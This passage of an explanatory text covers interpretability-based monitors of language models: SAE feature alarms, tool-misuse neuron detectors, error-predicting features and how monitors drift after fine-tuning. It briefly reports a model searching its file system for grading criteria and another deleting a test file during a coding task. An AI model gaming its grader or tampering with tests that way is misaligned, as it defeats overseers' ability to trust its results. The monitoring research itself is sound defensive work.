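The test data contained many injected faults, so precision would be much lower in a system where faults are rare. With all the percentiles, the monitor raised false alarms for a single type of fault on 0.2–0.4% of inputs without that fault, or 2,000 to 4,000 per million. A bit flip is also easier to detect than a change of topic in a language model, because it can multiply an activation enormously.

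### Monitors of language models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes using SAE features to monitor a language model during training. An automated program built pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a sampled transcript if a feature's highest activation on it was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A language model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which, for example, the monitored model was only reading about the concept, and they reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

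The flagged transcripts included real problems. For example, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for its task's grading criteria and eventually found them. But Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A limit at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so the sorting and manual review are essential.

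The system card also describes a likely gap in the dictionary. The model deleted a test file during a coding task, and a second model, trained to describe activations in words, mentioned grading in its descriptions for about 10% of the tokens. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspect the SAE was too small to learn one. Such descriptions can be wrong, but if these are right, no selection from that dictionary could have shown the concept directly.

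Reading features token by token also produces a lot of data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports thousands to millions of feature activations from even short transcripts. In preliminary work, researchers averaged the activation vectors over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. A language model judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out a turn from ten (74% against 95%). A monitor built on them would make one check per turn instead of hundreds, which would leave fewer chances for a false alarm. However, it could miss an event that lasts only a few tokens.

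The Japanese company Rakuten put SAE features into a commercial product to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents. The interpretability company Goodfire built the system with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The system runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message and gives the SAE's feature activations to a classifier. The classifier reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Llama answered in words. Larger models with similar accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. However, a smaller fine-tuned model matched or beat the SAE classifier, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a match. The results come from the developer's own account, which gives no false-alarm rate. The classifier could also draw on 32,768 features instead of a short list.

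Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested much smaller sets. They looked for three failures: calling a tool when none applies, failing to call one that the task requires, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. The table gives the AUC with more than 11,000 neurons, followed by the AUC with 34 to 55:

| Failure | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
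|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary call | 0.994, 0.996 | 0.996, 0.981 | 0.908, 0.966 |
| Missing call | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.895, 0.972 | 0.927, 0.811 |
| Wrong arguments | 0.886, 0.780 | 0.856, 0.809 | 0.868, 0.765 |

A separate search suggested that one or two neurons could be enough to detect missing calls, and 2 to 16 to detect unnecessary ones. However, the tests of both failures used only prompts on which the model failed in all eight attempts or in none, and borderline prompts would be harder. Random sets of neurons of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, did about as well as the selected ones. When many sets work about equally well, whoever builds the monitor can choose one whose neurons have clear labels.

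### Features that predict errors without causing them

An alarm can be useful even if the feature that triggers it has no effect on the output. But someone who reads "uncertainty about dates" on the dashboard may conclude that this uncertainty caused a wrong answer, or try to correct the answer by changing the feature.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested such conclusions on two Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers that used up to 1,000 SAE features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 6% of the errors, and one with a 10% rate would catch about a third.

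The researchers then looked for features that predicted errors only because of the format, including among those chosen by HalluSAE, an existing error detector that they adapted. They scored each feature on how much its activation depended on four things: the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four. This is a strict test, since 59% of features would fail by chance if the four scores were unrelated. But 95.5% of HalluSAE's features failed in every setting where the detector used them. Its AUC was 0.775, barely above the 0.761 for randomly chosen features.

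Finally, they changed features that had passed the test, one at a time, and checked the model's answer. Changing a selected feature within the question or the options rarely corrected a wrong answer, but it did so more often than changing a random active feature (0.189% of wrong answers compared with 0.058%). The same change could also push the model towards the right answer in one prompt format and away from it in another.

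Ke and colleagues similarly found that changing the neurons with the largest weights in their detector had no clearly greater effect than changing control neurons. To control tool use, they had to build separate directions from a much larger set of neurons. A monitor's features should therefore pass an intervention test before anyone treats them as causes.

### When the network or its inputs change

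A feature's alarm limits can become wrong even when the feature still distinguishes events perfectly. Munigety used SAE features in GPT-2 to detect which name completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With fixed limits, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% when he changed the places and objects, and to 4% when he reworded the sentence. At 4%, a million ordinary inputs would produce 30,000 more false alarms than at 1%. The AUC, which depends only on the order of the readings, stayed at 1.00 throughout, so setting new limits would be enough to fix the monitor here.

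New names were a bigger problem. For every new name, the feature in the dictionary that responded most strongly was outside the ten originally selected. A monitor could fail this way without raising any alarm, so someone has to test it regularly on fresh labelled examples.

The best position for reading the features can also change. When Ke and colleagues switched on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, readings taken before the reasoning barely predicted unnecessary calls, with an average precision of 0.083. Readings taken at the end of the reasoning reached 0.676. The researchers rebuilt their set of neurons for that position.

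Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it can alter the relationships between features even if the inputs stay the same. None of these studies measured how well a fixed subset survives it. The three-neuron layer shows why a larger residual doesn't always call for a new set. Suppose the monitor reads neurons 1 and 3, the best pair before fine-tuning:

| After fine-tuning | Retained by neurons 1 and 3 | Retained by the best pair |
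|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Correlations with neuron 2 fall from 0.6 to 0.2 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| The same, and neuron 2's variance rises from 1 to 4 | 38.7% | 84.0% |

In the second row, the average residual more than triples, but no other pair would do better. The user should refit the regression and set new limits, but can keep the dashboard labels if they still predict when the neurons fire. In the third row, the monitor needs neuron 2. After any fine-tuning, the user can run greedy selection again on new activations and compare how much variance the old and new sets retain on held-out text. For a monitor of a known property, the user can compare how often each set detects the property at the same false-alarm rate.

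If the monitor uses dictionary features, the user should also check whether the SAE still reconstructs the fine-tuned network's activations well. If it doesn't, the user needs to retrain the SAE and select features again, because the new dictionary may not contain the old ones.

Before adopting new limits, a person should look at the inputs whose readings have changed and find out why. If a program updated the limits automatically from recent inputs, harmful changes would gradually come to be treated as normal.
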